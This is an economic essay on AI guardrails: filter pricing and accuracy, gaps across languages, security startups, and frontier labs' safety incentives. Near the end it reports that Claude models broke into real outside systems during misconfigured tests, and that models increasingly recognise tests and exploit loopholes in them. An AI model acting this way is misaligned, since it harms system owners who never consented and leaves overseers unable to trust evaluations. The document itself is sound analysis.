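Content filters, also called guardrails, are software that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks or flags whatever breaks a policy. A company can test a filter on its own messages, often for free, whereas it can't easily check the work behind a supplier's SOC 2 report. Meta and OpenAI both let anyone download a filter, and Amazon cut the prices of its own by at least 80% in December 2024. The cheap filters handle ordinary abuse in English fairly well. They do worse in some other languages and on some specialist subjects, and it is less clear who will pay to improve them there.

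### How a guardrail works

Cloudflare runs a gateway that carries messages between an application and the AI model behind it. Liao, in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, describes how its guardrail handles a message:

1. Someone types a message to, say, a shop's chatbot. The gateway holds the message and runs it through a filter.
2. The filter compares the message with a list of hazards and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, along with the hazard it found.
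3. If the message is unsafe, the gateway blocks it or just flags it, depending on the shop's settings. A blocked message never reaches the model, so the shop doesn't pay for a reply.
4. Otherwise, the model writes a reply, and the filter checks that too before the customer sees it.

In Liao's example, a user asks how to steal company data without getting caught. The filter classifies this as a non-violent crime, and the user sees only a notice that the gateway blocked the prompt.

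Checking the reply separately matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to buy a tiger in America and is told to steal one from a zoo.

This kind of filter estimates the probability that a text breaks the policy, and the application blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more innocent messages. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to "kill" a computer process.

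False alarms can easily outnumber correct ones, because most messages are harmless. Meta released Llama Guard 4, a recent version of its free filter, in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025). In Meta's own English test, which NVIDIA reports, the filter caught 69% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Suppose a shop's chatbot writes 100,000 replies a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. At those rates, the filter would stop 690 harmful replies, miss 310, and block 10,890 harmless ones. Everyday replies are probably easier to judge than the ones in Meta's test, so the shop might see far fewer false alarms. But a shop that did see this many would soon raise the filter's threshold or switch it off.

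### Built-in policies and policies the user writes

To build the first Llama Guard, Meta's researchers wrote a policy with six categories of harm and had in-house experts label 13,997 user messages and the replies to them. They then trained a small language model on these examples, on one machine with eight chips. The computing was cheap by the standards of AI companies, so the experts' time was probably a large part of the cost. The categories were unevenly represented, with 3,915 user messages about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide or self-harm. Llama Guard 3 has 14 hazard categories and covers eight languages, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*.

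OpenAI's Moderation API, which is free for developers, works similarly. It learned from thousands of labelled examples and does not take as input the policy its labellers followed. If the policy changes, someone has to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for checking text against a policy the developer writes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes the policy and the text together and reasons before giving a verdict. A gaming forum could start flagging posts about cheating by writing a few paragraphs, and could change the rule the next day. Llama Guard, an older filter, also receives its policy as text and can follow different policies to some extent, but Meta trained it mainly on its own policy.

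A small company can download gpt-oss-safeguard for free but must still pay to run it. OpenAI acknowledges that the model can be slow and need a lot of computing, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out what its own, similar tool should read. Even so, this kind of reasoning has taken up to 16% of all the computing in some of its recent launches.

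The filter gpt-oss-safeguard also needs a policy, and it comes without a default one. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that the developers of another filter had to write their own policy to test it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. OpenAI therefore published free policies on six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. It said these did not include everything in its internal policies, and it left developers to adapt and translate them.

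### How far the price has fallen

Amazon Web Services (AWS) charges for filtering by the "text unit" of up to 1,000 characters. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced price cuts of 80% for content filters and 85% for denied topics, a feature that lets a customer ban a subject such as investment advice. Both now cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units, which implies earlier prices of $0.75 and $1.00.

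The price was still $0.15 in August 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list. A newer interface offers content filters for $0.07, but that price excludes the check for attempts to manipulate the model, which the ordinary filter includes. Adding the check costs $0.08, which brings the total back to $0.15.

AWS gives the example of a customer support chatbot that answers 1,000 queries an hour. Each query has 200 characters (one text unit), and each reply has 1,500 characters (two text units). Over a 30-day month, that makes 720,000 queries and 2.16 million text units.

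| Filtering for one month | Cost |
|---|---|
| Amazon content filters at the old price | $1,620 |
| Amazon content filters at the current price | $324 |
| Content filters and denied topics at the old prices | $3,780 |
| Content filters and denied topics at the current prices | $648 |
| Smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, hosted by Amazon | about $180 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | $0 |

The gpt-oss-safeguard figure is based on a policy of roughly 750 words and about 150 words of reasoning for each check. A longer policy would cost more.

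Writing the same replies with GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced OpenAI model, would cost about $3,600 at Amazon's prices, so the $324 filter would add 9%. With the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the replies would cost about $360, and the filter would nearly double the bill. A company on a tight budget might still do without a filter.

### Why model sellers give filters away

A free filter complements the model and can pay for itself by increasing model sales. Suppose a seller has 100 customers like the one in AWS's example, keeps $1,000 a month from each after other costs, and would spend $50 a month per customer to run a filter. Giving the filter to all of them costs $5,000 a month. If six more companies sign up because they no longer fear an embarrassing reply, the seller earns $5,700 a month from them after paying for their filters, and comes out ahead. A vendor that sells only guardrails could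 not recover the cost this way because it has no model to sell.

For the same reason, the seller has a limited incentive to improve a filter it gives away. The seller gains from making the filter good enough to reassure likely customers, but further improvements may attract very few new ones.

*OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that some people questioned whether OpenAI also released gpt-oss-safeguard partly to reduce an advantage held by Anthropic. Business customers liked Anthropic's Claude models partly for their reputation for stronger safety controls, and Anthropic already used classifiers that check text against written rules. If any developer could download a similar classifier, those controls would do less to distinguish Claude from its competitors.

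This is an interpretation of OpenAI's motives, and the article has no evidence from inside the company to support it. OpenAI referred Fortune to its announcement, which describes helping developers and the safety community. The release could have served both purposes. It is also unclear how much the release weakened Anthropic's position, since Anthropic's customers were buying a model with safeguards already in place, and a downloadable filter takes work to set up.

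The free filter probably gave small companies protection they would not have paid for. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Fortune that it was probably useful to small enterprises that couldn't train such a model. Companies that could have trained their own may simply have saved money, as Tsoy's model of crowding out would predict. Nobody seems to have measured how much either group now spends.

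A company can also stop supporting a product it gives away. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta worried developers who had built on its open-weight Llama models when it released a proprietary model, Muse Spark, in 2026. Meta returned to open-weight releases that August with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Developers who have downloaded Llama Guard can keep using it whatever Meta does, but Meta has no obligation to update the filter as new kinds of abuse appear.

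### ROOST and shared safety tools

A nonprofit called ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is trying to make free safety software less dependent on any one company. It started in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025).

The chat platform Discord learned the risk of relying on a single supplier in 2018, when Twitter bought Smyte, a moderation service Discord used. Twitter cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase, and Discord had to build its own tools. Safety engineers elsewhere told ROOST that they rebuilt the same software from scratch whenever they changed jobs. Few platforms compete on their moderation consoles, so most lose little by sharing them.

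ROOST now maintains two main tools with help from outside contributors. Discord donated Osprey, which helps staff investigate harmful content and respond to incidents. According to *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025), ROOST bought Coop, which organizes human review of posts, from the company Cove and has since extended it. A committee of technical leaders from different organizations guides the design of the tools.

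OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, and ROOST helped test it and write its documentation. ROOST also runs a community where developers share policies and advice. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the model as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. That is true of the published version, but someone would have to pay for more training to produce a better one.

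ROOST is in a much stronger position than OpenSSL was before Heartbleed, because it has had paid staff and large sponsors from the start. But Meta, Reddit and Snap, which were not among its launch partners, can still use much of what it publishes. François also wrote that some of the most urgently needed free tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable at the end of 2025. ROOST will need continuing income to fill those gaps, which its launch donations don't guarantee.

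### Languages that the basic version leaves out

AWS added French and Spanish to its guardrails two days after announcing its price cuts (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages*, 2024). Its basic "Classic" tier still supports only English, French and Spanish. In June 2025, AWS introduced a "Standard" tier that it said covered up to 60 languages and handled misspellings better (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). AWS says the Standard tier also detects manipulation more reliably and can find harmful text hidden in computer code (AWS, *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*).

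The better tier costs no more, unlike Microsoft's premium logs. But customers must agree to let AWS process their text in other regions, which a hospital or government office may not be free to do. AWS runs a separate European sovereign cloud for customers with strict rules about where their data goes. The *Amazon Bedrock pricing* page for that cloud lists only the Classic tier, at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units. A Polish ministry using it could therefore pay more than an American shop for a filter that doesn't cover Polish.

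A long list of supported languages can also be misleading. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* has more than 80 entries for the Standard tier's content filters, but AWS has tuned the filters for only 17 of them and just tested the filters on the rest. Hausa, Amharic and Zulu are not on the list, and AWS warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters in Southeast Asia, using texts in seven of the region's languages, including Burmese, Tamil and Thai, each paired with an English version. One part of the test used ordinary harmful and harmless requests translated from existing English tests. Another used requests for content about things people should not do in a particular country, such as breaking a local taboo, and local people judged which of these requests were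 harmful.

The scores below are for user messages. They run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a filter rates harmful messages as riskier than harmless ones.

| Filter | Ordinary requests, English | Ordinary requests, Southeast Asian languages | Local taboos, English | Local taboos, Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (larger version) | 93.9 | 90.4 | 56.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
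| Qwen3Guard (largest version) | 94.1 | 90.6 | 55.0 | 45.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 45.5 | 40.3 |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 33.8 |

Changing the language usually lowered a filter's score by several points, and scores were lowest in Tamil and Burmese. Changing the subject lowered scores far more, even in English. The scoring method may explain part of this larger drop, because it produces lower scores when harmful examples are rare, and the test counted borderline requests about taboos as harmless. But scores also fell by about 21 points for replies, where the test counted borderline cases as harmful, so the filters probably do lack local knowledge.

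Llama Guard 4 also did worse than Llama Guard 3 on every measure in the table, although Meta's own tests had found it about as good or better overall. A developer in Bangkok who upgraded to the newer free version could have lost some protection without knowing it.

A developer can describe local taboos in the written policy that some filters read, but such instructions seem to help only if the model knows enough to apply them. Tasawong and colleagues tried something close to this by telling three general-purpose models to consider the country's norms. The score in local languages rose by 7.3 points for a model that had already learned from many Southeast Asian texts, but fell slightly for GPT-4o and a large Llama model. OpenAI has not shown how well gpt-oss-safeguard handles local taboos, because the language tests in the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* cover the model's use as a chatbot,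 not as a filter.

Language gaps may close without help from Meta or Amazon. Qwen3Guard, a free filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, covers up to 119 languages and dialects and matched or beat the American products on ordinary requests. *CREST* (2025) describes a way to cover 100 languages by training on only 13, which avoids paying for examples in each one. *SEA-Guard* (2026) presents filters built for Southeast Asia. In November 2026, *PGuard* reported that its filter scored 0.788 out of 1 on a test with images and several languages, against 0.509 for Llama Guard 4. Researchers choose tests that suit their own filters, but the difference is large.

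The models themselves also refuse some requests, so users still have some protection when a filter is weak. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models' built-in safeguards were usually only slightly weaker outside English. The safeguards were strongest against violations of intellectual property. This may be because companies spend most on preventing harms that could get them sued, or because such requests are easier to recognize.

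### Specialist subjects and false alarms

Legal advice is a hard subject for filters because lawyers and court staff often need to discuss crime. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on harmless legal material. On one set, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 87.5% of the examples on average, Amazon's filter flagged 15%, and OpenAI's two moderation models flagged almost none. The rates for each risk category mostly come in steps of 10 or 20 percentage points, which suggests that each category had only five or ten examples, so these rates are rough.

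A filter can also have a low false-alarm rate because it flags too little. One that never flags anything has no false alarms, and several filters in this test had a false-alarm rate of zero.

Results also vary widely from test to test. Mozilla.ai measured a false-alarm rate of 2.8% for Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, a set of harmless messages that contain alarming words. On another test of harmless requests, the rate was 12.6%. On the legal examples in *Poly-Guard*, it was 62.5% for the smaller version and 82.5% for the larger one. ShieldGemma, a family of free filters from Google, raised no false alarms on those examples, but *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guardrails, found that it blocked large amounts of safe content.

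Newer research filters do well on XSTest, with false-alarm rates of 4.8% for Arbiter and 4.0% for its successor in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). But a law firm can't tell from those figures how often either filter would interrupt its work. A content filter is easier to check than an audit, but it is still partly a credence good because the firm will mostly hear about false alarms rather than harmful content the filter misses.

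Customers lose some protection because they don't adjust their filters. Tasawong and colleagues found that two popular free filters best balanced catching harm against avoiding false alarms at a threshold of about 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. Finding the right threshold requires no licence fee, but it does require labelled examples from the customer's own language and line of work.

### Who pays for the harder cases

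Better filtering for a rarely used language might cost more than it is worth, so uneven quality doesn't prove underprovision. But a rough calculation suggests that better filtering would be worth the cost for at least some of Southeast Asia, which has more than 671 million people. Tasawong and colleagues paid their annotators $18 an hour. If labelling one exchange takes five minutes, labelling as many as Meta used for the first Llama Guard would cost about $21,000 per language. Having four people check each one, as they did for the taboo requests, would raise that to $84,000. Recruiting and training would add more, and the researchers could not find qualified annotators for Laos, Cambodia, Brunei or East Timor. Even so, the cost would be small relative to the number of people who might benefit.

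A model seller may still earn too little from Burmese customers to justify the expense, and a single shop in Yangon would certainly earn too little. The Singaporean government's National Research Foundation paid for the Southeast Asian benchmark, since vendors have little reason to fund shared benchmarks themselves.

For now, AWS advises customers to test their guardrails in every language they intend to use. If 100 small companies follow that advice for Tamil and keep the results to themselves, they will have paid for much the same test 100 times.

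## AI security startups and the larger companies that absorb them

A startup that sells only guardrails has to compete with free filters from Meta and OpenAI. Investors still fund AI security startups, and HiddenLayer and Zenity together raised $225 million in August and September 2026. Other startups have sold to larger security companies, which add the startups' software to their existing products. The chance of such a sale influences which protections investors fund. After a sale, the new owner decides whether to keep improving the software.

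### What the startups sell

Suppose a small clinic gives an AI agent (a model that can act by using other software) access to its email and appointment book. The security executive Lenny Zeltser sorts most of the products that could protect the clinic into four groups.

Runtime guardrails inspect messages and stored data while the agent works. Besides looking for abusive text, a guardrail might detect a patient's test results in an email the agent is about to send and remove them.

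Identity products treat the agent somewhat like an employee. They give it a login, limit which files it can open, and let the clinic cancel its access if it misbehaves. Canceling access is harder if the agent has already passed part of its work to another agent.

Model scanners check a downloaded model for tampering before anyone runs it, and some also test it for weaknesses. The remaining startups secure the tools that agents use, such as a plug-in that connects an agent to an appointment book.

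Startups had less opportunity where AI produced new versions of things that security companies already protected. For example, code-scanning companies such as Snyk and Checkmarx extended their products to cover AI-generated code. Agents' logins and the text going into and out of a model were less familiar to security companies, and Zeltser found startups and established companies competing to protect both.

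### A catalog of 239 products

Zeltser and Sounil Yu maintain the AI Defense Matrix Catalog, a list of products that defend AI systems. They place each product on a 48-cell grid. The eight rows are things to protect, such as models, training data and agents' identities. The six columns are activities from a US government cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

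Zeltser explains that they list only products that are on sale or in public preview, and that they use AI tools to check vendors' claims against public sources. A network monitor with a built-in chatbot doesn't qualify, because it uses AI to protect the network rather than AI itself.

In July 2026, the catalog had 239 products. Almost half of them protected runtime data, which is one cell of the grid. Most products cover several cells, and Zeltser and Yu recorded 312 instances of a product covering a cell in the "protect" column and 302 in the "detect" column. Only nine products helped customers respond to an AI incident, and two helped them recover from one. More than a quarter of the cells had no products.

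A cell in the grid that has many entries may still be poorly served. About a third of all entries describe a secondary feature of a product, and public sources can confirm that a feature exists without showing how well it works.

Other companies had already acquired more than one in ten of the products, which means at least 24.

### Which products Care expects to survive

Zorz (2026) interviewed Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*. Care expects larger platforms to absorb model scanning, lists of the components in an AI system, and most of the tools that check AI systems for insecure settings. He also thinks standalone detectors of prompt injection (instructions planted in text to hijack a model) are "on borrowed time", because gateway vendors and model providers will build detection into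 their products.

He expects the products that last to be those that decide whether to allow an agent's action when the agent attempts it. To decide well, they need to know whom the agent is acting for. The clinic's receptionist might be allowed to have the agent move an appointment but not open a psychiatrist's notes.

Care bases this on fraud detection, a market he helped define at the research firm Gartner. Early on, fraud didn't clearly belong to the payments, risk or IT department, and none of them had a budget for it. One vendor sold software that recognized a customer's device, another sold a set of rules, and others looked for unusual behavior. Fraud detection became a proper market when buyers realized that they had to combine these signals and approve or reject each payment immediately. Care sees today's guardrails and scanners as similar fragments.

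The comparison is reasonable, but fraud prevention has an advantage as a business. A bank that refunds stolen money knows roughly what fraud costs it, so it can judge whether a product is worth buying. A clinic may never learn that its AI agent sent records to the wrong person, and the patient bears much of the harm. Customers must also decide what their agents may do before a product can enforce those limits. Zeltser quotes the security writer Frank Wang, who thinks the industry hasn't fully worked out which guardrails to enforce or how much autonomy to give a company's own agents.

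The blog post *Betting against the models* agrees with Care about prompt injection. AI companies release new models every 6 to 12 months, and one release could fix the flaw that a startup's entire product was built to patch. But the post is also skeptical of controls like those Care expects to survive, arguing that restricting an agent's context defeats its purpose. That objection seems too strong for the clinic, whose agent can book appointments without reading anyone's test results. There is also some demand for such controls. In a survey of security chiefs described in Upstarts Media's *These Startups Can Capitalize On AI Security's Coming Boom (And Doom)*, 21% chose access and control for agents as their most worrying AI threat for the coming year, more than chose any other.

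### Acquisitions since 2024

Several acquisitions fit Care's forecast. Protect AI, a startup known for scanning models, bought the guardrail maker Laiyer AI in January 2024. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, finished buying Protect AI in July 2025, and its Prisma AIRS product now combines model scanning, simulated attacks and live protection for agents. In September 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced plans to buy Pangea, which sold guardrails. Palo Alto also bought Portkey, an AI gateway, in 2026. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto's product chief, argued that this spares customers from assembling separate products, according to Palo Alto Networks.

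Care's own examples fit his forecast less well. He told Zorz that Cisco had bought Astrix, 1Password had bought Apono, and Check Point had moved to buy Cyata, all to add identity security for agents and other software to their platforms. Controlling what agents may do is close to the business he expects to survive. His forecast can still be right if customers keep choosing and paying for these controls separately after Cisco owns them, because the product category would then survive even though the startup did not. Most of these deals also came before the forecast, so they are not an independent test of it.

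A safety feature can become part of a larger platform without becoming a commodity. On Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives described Prisma AIRS as the fastest-scaling product in the company's history. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* that demand for AI security also helped the company beat expectations in the quarterly results it published in November 2026. So customers will pay for AI security from a platform vendor, although Palo Alto's figures don't show how much they would pay for the model scanner alone.

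HiddenLayer checks models for tampering, tests them for weaknesses and monitors live systems for prompt injection, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). Care expects most of these functions to be absorbed into other companies' products, and HiddenLayer is the best evidence against that. The company raised $100 million in September, after a year in which it signed more than 50 new customers and its annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold (HiddenLayer, 2026). It also says it helps a leading model provider protect more than 700 million weekly users. If so, at least one model provider still buys some of its security from outside.

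HiddenLayer did not disclose the revenue it started from, or how much of the growth came from scanning models. It plans to spend much of the new money on stopping agents from misusing tools or taking unauthorized actions, which is much closer to what Care expects to last. Zenity (2026), which raised $125 million a month earlier, also secures agents. Both rounds show that a startup can still raise a lot of money without selling itself to a platform. Model scanning still may not remain a separate business, and some of the investors may be counting on a sale later.

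### How the prospect of a sale affects investment

An investor who expects a large company to buy a startup can profit from a product that would not last long on its own. In an invented example, an investor can afford to back only one of two startups, each of which needs $6 million. One would build a detector for a new kind of attack and earn $4 million before larger companies copied it. The other would build software that reverses an agent's mistakes and earn $7 million over many years.

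If neither startup could find a buyer, the investor would choose the reversal software, since the detector would lose $2 million. But suppose the detector startup has a one-in-four chance of selling itself for $20 million to a large security company that doesn't want to spend a year building its own version. The detector's expected return is then a quarter of $20 million plus three quarters of $4 million, or $8 million, so the investor chooses it instead.

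Customers may benefit from this because they get the detector sooner and from a company they already deal with. The buyer might not pay $20 million unless it expected customers to value the product. But the founders earn most of their reward for quickly building something that fits into a platform, and much less for maintaining it.

When competitors can copy features quickly, it becomes more important for a startup to find a buyer. Axios reported that investors were preparing for whole categories of security products to collapse into broader platforms. One of them, Dave DeWalt, estimated that 99% of the companies exhibiting at the 2026 RSAC, a large security conference, "will die" because competitors can now copy features so quickly. This is a rough estimate, but an investor who believes anything like it would want a startup to win customers or find a buyer soon.

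Palo Alto Networks' *What’s shaping the AI agent security market in 2026* describes large vendors racing to fill gaps by buying other companies instead of building everything themselves.

There is little public evidence on how well these sales pay. Paladin Capital Group's *Paladin led the Series A and follow-on financings for CalypsoAI* says the planned sale of CalypsoAI, an AI security startup that had raised more than $40 million, would bring "excellent returns" to Paladin's investors. It gives no figure, and investors rarely describe their own sales as disappointing when they announce them.

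Funding data are consistent with investors making small bets. Zeltser cites an analysis by Mike Privette, which found that AI security accounted for 9% of cybersecurity funding deals over three years but only 3% of the money. The average AI security deal was therefore about a third the size of the average cybersecurity deal. Privette's count includes products that use AI for ordinary security, so investment in protecting AI itself was smaller still. He interpreted the pattern as a sign that established companies were absorbing AI security, much as they had absorbed cloud security. It could also mean that most of these startups were young and needed little money.

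Cybersecurity funding has since become more concentrated. Zorz reports that it rose by about 50% in the third quarter of 2026, while the number of deals fell at every stage. HiddenLayer and Zenity both raised their money in that quarter.

### What happened to LLM Guard

LLM Guard is a free guardrail that any developer can download and run. It has 15 scanners for messages going into a model and 20 for the replies, which check for problems such as prompt injection, abusive language and leaked passwords. When Protect AI bought the tool's maker, Laiyer AI, it said developers were downloading LLM Guard more than 2.5 million times a month (Protect AI, 2024). Protect AI planned to sell an expanded version and keep offering the free one.

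Protect AI's free tool, LLM Guard, had its last release in May 2025 (Cankurt, *LLM Guard*). Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI that July (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) and announced by October that its own product, Prisma AIRS, fully incorporated Protect AI's technology (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). LLM Guard received no further updates, and its owners archived it on July 9, 2026 (Ben, *LLM Guard Is Archived*). People can still copy the code, but nobody can change the official version. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a competing product.

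The purchase probably contributed to this, though the last release came before the deal closed. A popular free tool helps a small company find customers for its paid version. Palo Alto already has more than 70,000 customers, so it needs the publicity less, and LLM Guard does for free some of what Palo Alto sells in Prisma AIRS. This explanation is a guess based on Palo Alto's incentives, not one the company has given.

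LLM Guard still installs and runs normally, but it will gradually become less effective. If an AI company changes the format of its access keys, the scanner for leaked secrets may not recognize the new ones, and nobody will retrain the prompt injection detector as attackers find new methods. Developers who know this can switch to a free alternative that is still maintained, such as NeMo Guardrails, or to *llm-guardrails-maintained*, a copy of LLM Guard that outside developers have published on PyPI and promise to keep patched. The users most at risk are those who installed LLM Guard and forgot about it, because a filter usually gives no warning when it misses an attack.

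Invariant Labs had a scanner and studied the security of AI agents. Its work included AgentDojo, a set of tests that measures how much usefulness agents lose when they become more secure. Snyk bought the company in June 2025 and said the purchase deepened its "research bench", according to *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs* (Dhanave, 2025).

Snyk still develops the scanner, now called *Agent Scan*, which finds the AI agents on a computer and the tools connected to them. According to its instructions, users now have to sign up with Snyk and get an access token first. Snyk may have kept the scanner because it brings in developers who could buy its other security products. Palo Alto had less to gain from LLM Guard, which developers could run without any contact with the company.

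Two cases are too few to show how often an acquisition ends a product. Ben mentions two AI development tools that also stopped growing after acquisitions. Helicone went into maintenance mode, and Humanloop shut down after joining Anthropic. But he was writing for customers who might need a replacement, so he had no reason to list products that did well. Zeltser advises buyers to ask in advance what would happen to their contract and data if another company bought the vendor. This advice could have helped Discord before Twitter bought its moderation supplier.

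### Why so few products help after an incident

The catalog lists nine response products and two recovery products, far fewer than the hundred or more that protect runtime data. But these counts don't measure spending, and a company can prepare for incidents without buying a product made for AI.

Zeltser's main explanation is that response and recovery depend on people. If the clinic's agent sends records to the wrong patients, somebody has to work out what happened, decide whether to switch the agent off, and call the people affected. Yu had noticed the same pattern in ordinary cybersecurity, where defenders rely more on technology before an attack and more on people afterwards. The State Department's discovery of the Microsoft hackers also depended on staff who had spent years studying suspicious mailbox access.

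Some of the empty cells reflect how Zeltser and Yu built the catalog. They left out general governance software, which partly explains why the "govern" column has so few products. For the computers that run AI models, *The AI Defense Matrix* (Zeltser and Yu, 2026) lists generic incident response and generic restoration as the relevant controls, so a customer may already own what it needs. Zeltser also acknowledges that they aren't certain they grouped the eight kinds of asset correctly. A different grouping could change the number of empty cells even if the market stayed the same.

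These explanations don't fully account for the shortage. Coverage falls more steeply in AI security than Yu found in ordinary cybersecurity. Zeltser and Yu also searched specifically for response and recovery products, and mostly found announcements, promised features and general recovery tools with an AI label. Vendors would be unlikely to advertise response and recovery products if they thought nobody wanted them.

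The most convincing gap is in reversing an agent's actions. Suppose the clinic's agent wrongly moves 400 appointments overnight, and staff make 50 correct changes in the morning before anyone notices. Restoring the previous day's backup would erase the 50 correct changes too. The clinic needs a record of what the agent changed and a way to undo only that. Rubrik sells software for rolling back agents' actions, but the only other recovery product in the catalog, from Hirundo, removes things a model has learned.

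Proving underprovision would still require comparing the cost of better recovery with all the harm it would prevent. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, or measured how much companies spend on staff who handle AI incidents. There is some reason to suspect they spend too little. The clinic would count its own staff's time when deciding what to buy, but it might give less weight to patients who missed treatment because of the mix-up.

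Companies also won't pay to respond to incidents they haven't noticed. HiddenLayer reports that nearly a third of organizations in its 2026 survey couldn't say for certain whether they had suffered an AI-related breach. HiddenLayer sells detection software, so it benefits from that finding. But if the figure is roughly right, many companies still can't detect breaches reliably, despite the many products for doing so. Legal duties to report incidents may increase demand for response tools, at least among the companies they cover.

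Zeltser recommends assigning each gap to a named employee until more products exist. A bank with a security team can do this, but a clinic with six employees may have nobody with the training or the time. If the market supplies too little protection, small customers are therefore probably the worst affected.

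## AI safeguards that mostly protect people other than the customer

If a clinic can't find software to undo its AI agent's mistakes, a startup could make money by selling it some. But the possible victims of a biological attack are not customers of the developer whose model helped the attacker. They depend on safety work by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training for safety reasons. Those delays give some evidence of what leads a developer to pay to protect strangers.

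### Who gains from each kind of safety work

| Safety work | Who mainly gains | What the developer gets back | Whether customers can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a model reliable | Customers | Sales | Partly, by using the model |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | The public | Less risk of a disaster and the blame for it | Hardly, though they notice mistaken refusals |
| Containing agents during tests | Owners of outside systems | Safer systems of its own, fewer scandals | No |
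| Testing for dangerous abilities | The public, and rivals who copy the tests | Early warning of problems | Only from what the developer publishes |
| Studying how models work inside | The public, and rivals who read the results | Tools for finding and fixing misbehavior | No |

Reliability wins customers, so developers will pay for it anyway. But most customers would not notice if a developer halved its spending on the other work in the table.

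Several developers pay for biological safeguards. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that multiple companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic also rewards outsiders who find ways around its classifiers. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as the hundreds of people taking part combined. It reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed its own work, but the spending seems to have won few if any sales.

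One developer's safeguards may not protect the public much if other models are equally capable, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. This is Varian's weakest-party case. Suppose three developers have models good enough to help make a pathogen. Two each spend $30 million a year blocking such requests, and the third spends nothing. The attacker uses the third model, so the $60 million mostly protects the two careful companies from blame. A developer's safeguards therefore do the most good while its model is well ahead of competitors' and open-weight models.

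Testing for dangerous abilities has a different problem. As with SOC 2 audits, the company being tested pays for results that may count against it. If a test shows that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer must build safeguards or delay the release. Good tests are also getting harder to design. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognize when they are in a test and to exploit loopholes in it. Every developer could use a better test, so each has some reason to wait for another to invent one.

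Containment means the barriers around an agent during a test, such as a practice network with no route to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which a misconfiguration gave Claude models internet access during cybersecurity tests, and the models broke into real outside systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

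Even so, developers have more reason to prevent break-ins than to prevent the diffuse, delayed or untraceable harms that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, because a break-in happens on a particular date and has a victim who can complain or sue. Containment also protects the developer's own systems, so even a company that did not care about outsiders would pay something for it.

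### Wanting rivals to copy

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model rather than what the model writes. Once a developer publishes its findings, rivals can use them for free. A company that cared only about profit would therefore have reason to publish less or do less of the research.

Anthropic's chief executive wants other companies to copy its responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others feel pressure to match it. Much of this pressure comes from hiring. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

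On this account, safety sets a company apart when it recruits researchers. That may be a stronger incentive than sales, since researchers can judge safety work much better than retailers can. A little support for this comes from outside management. Coxon, a former employee, joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, according to the website The State of AI, and later described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

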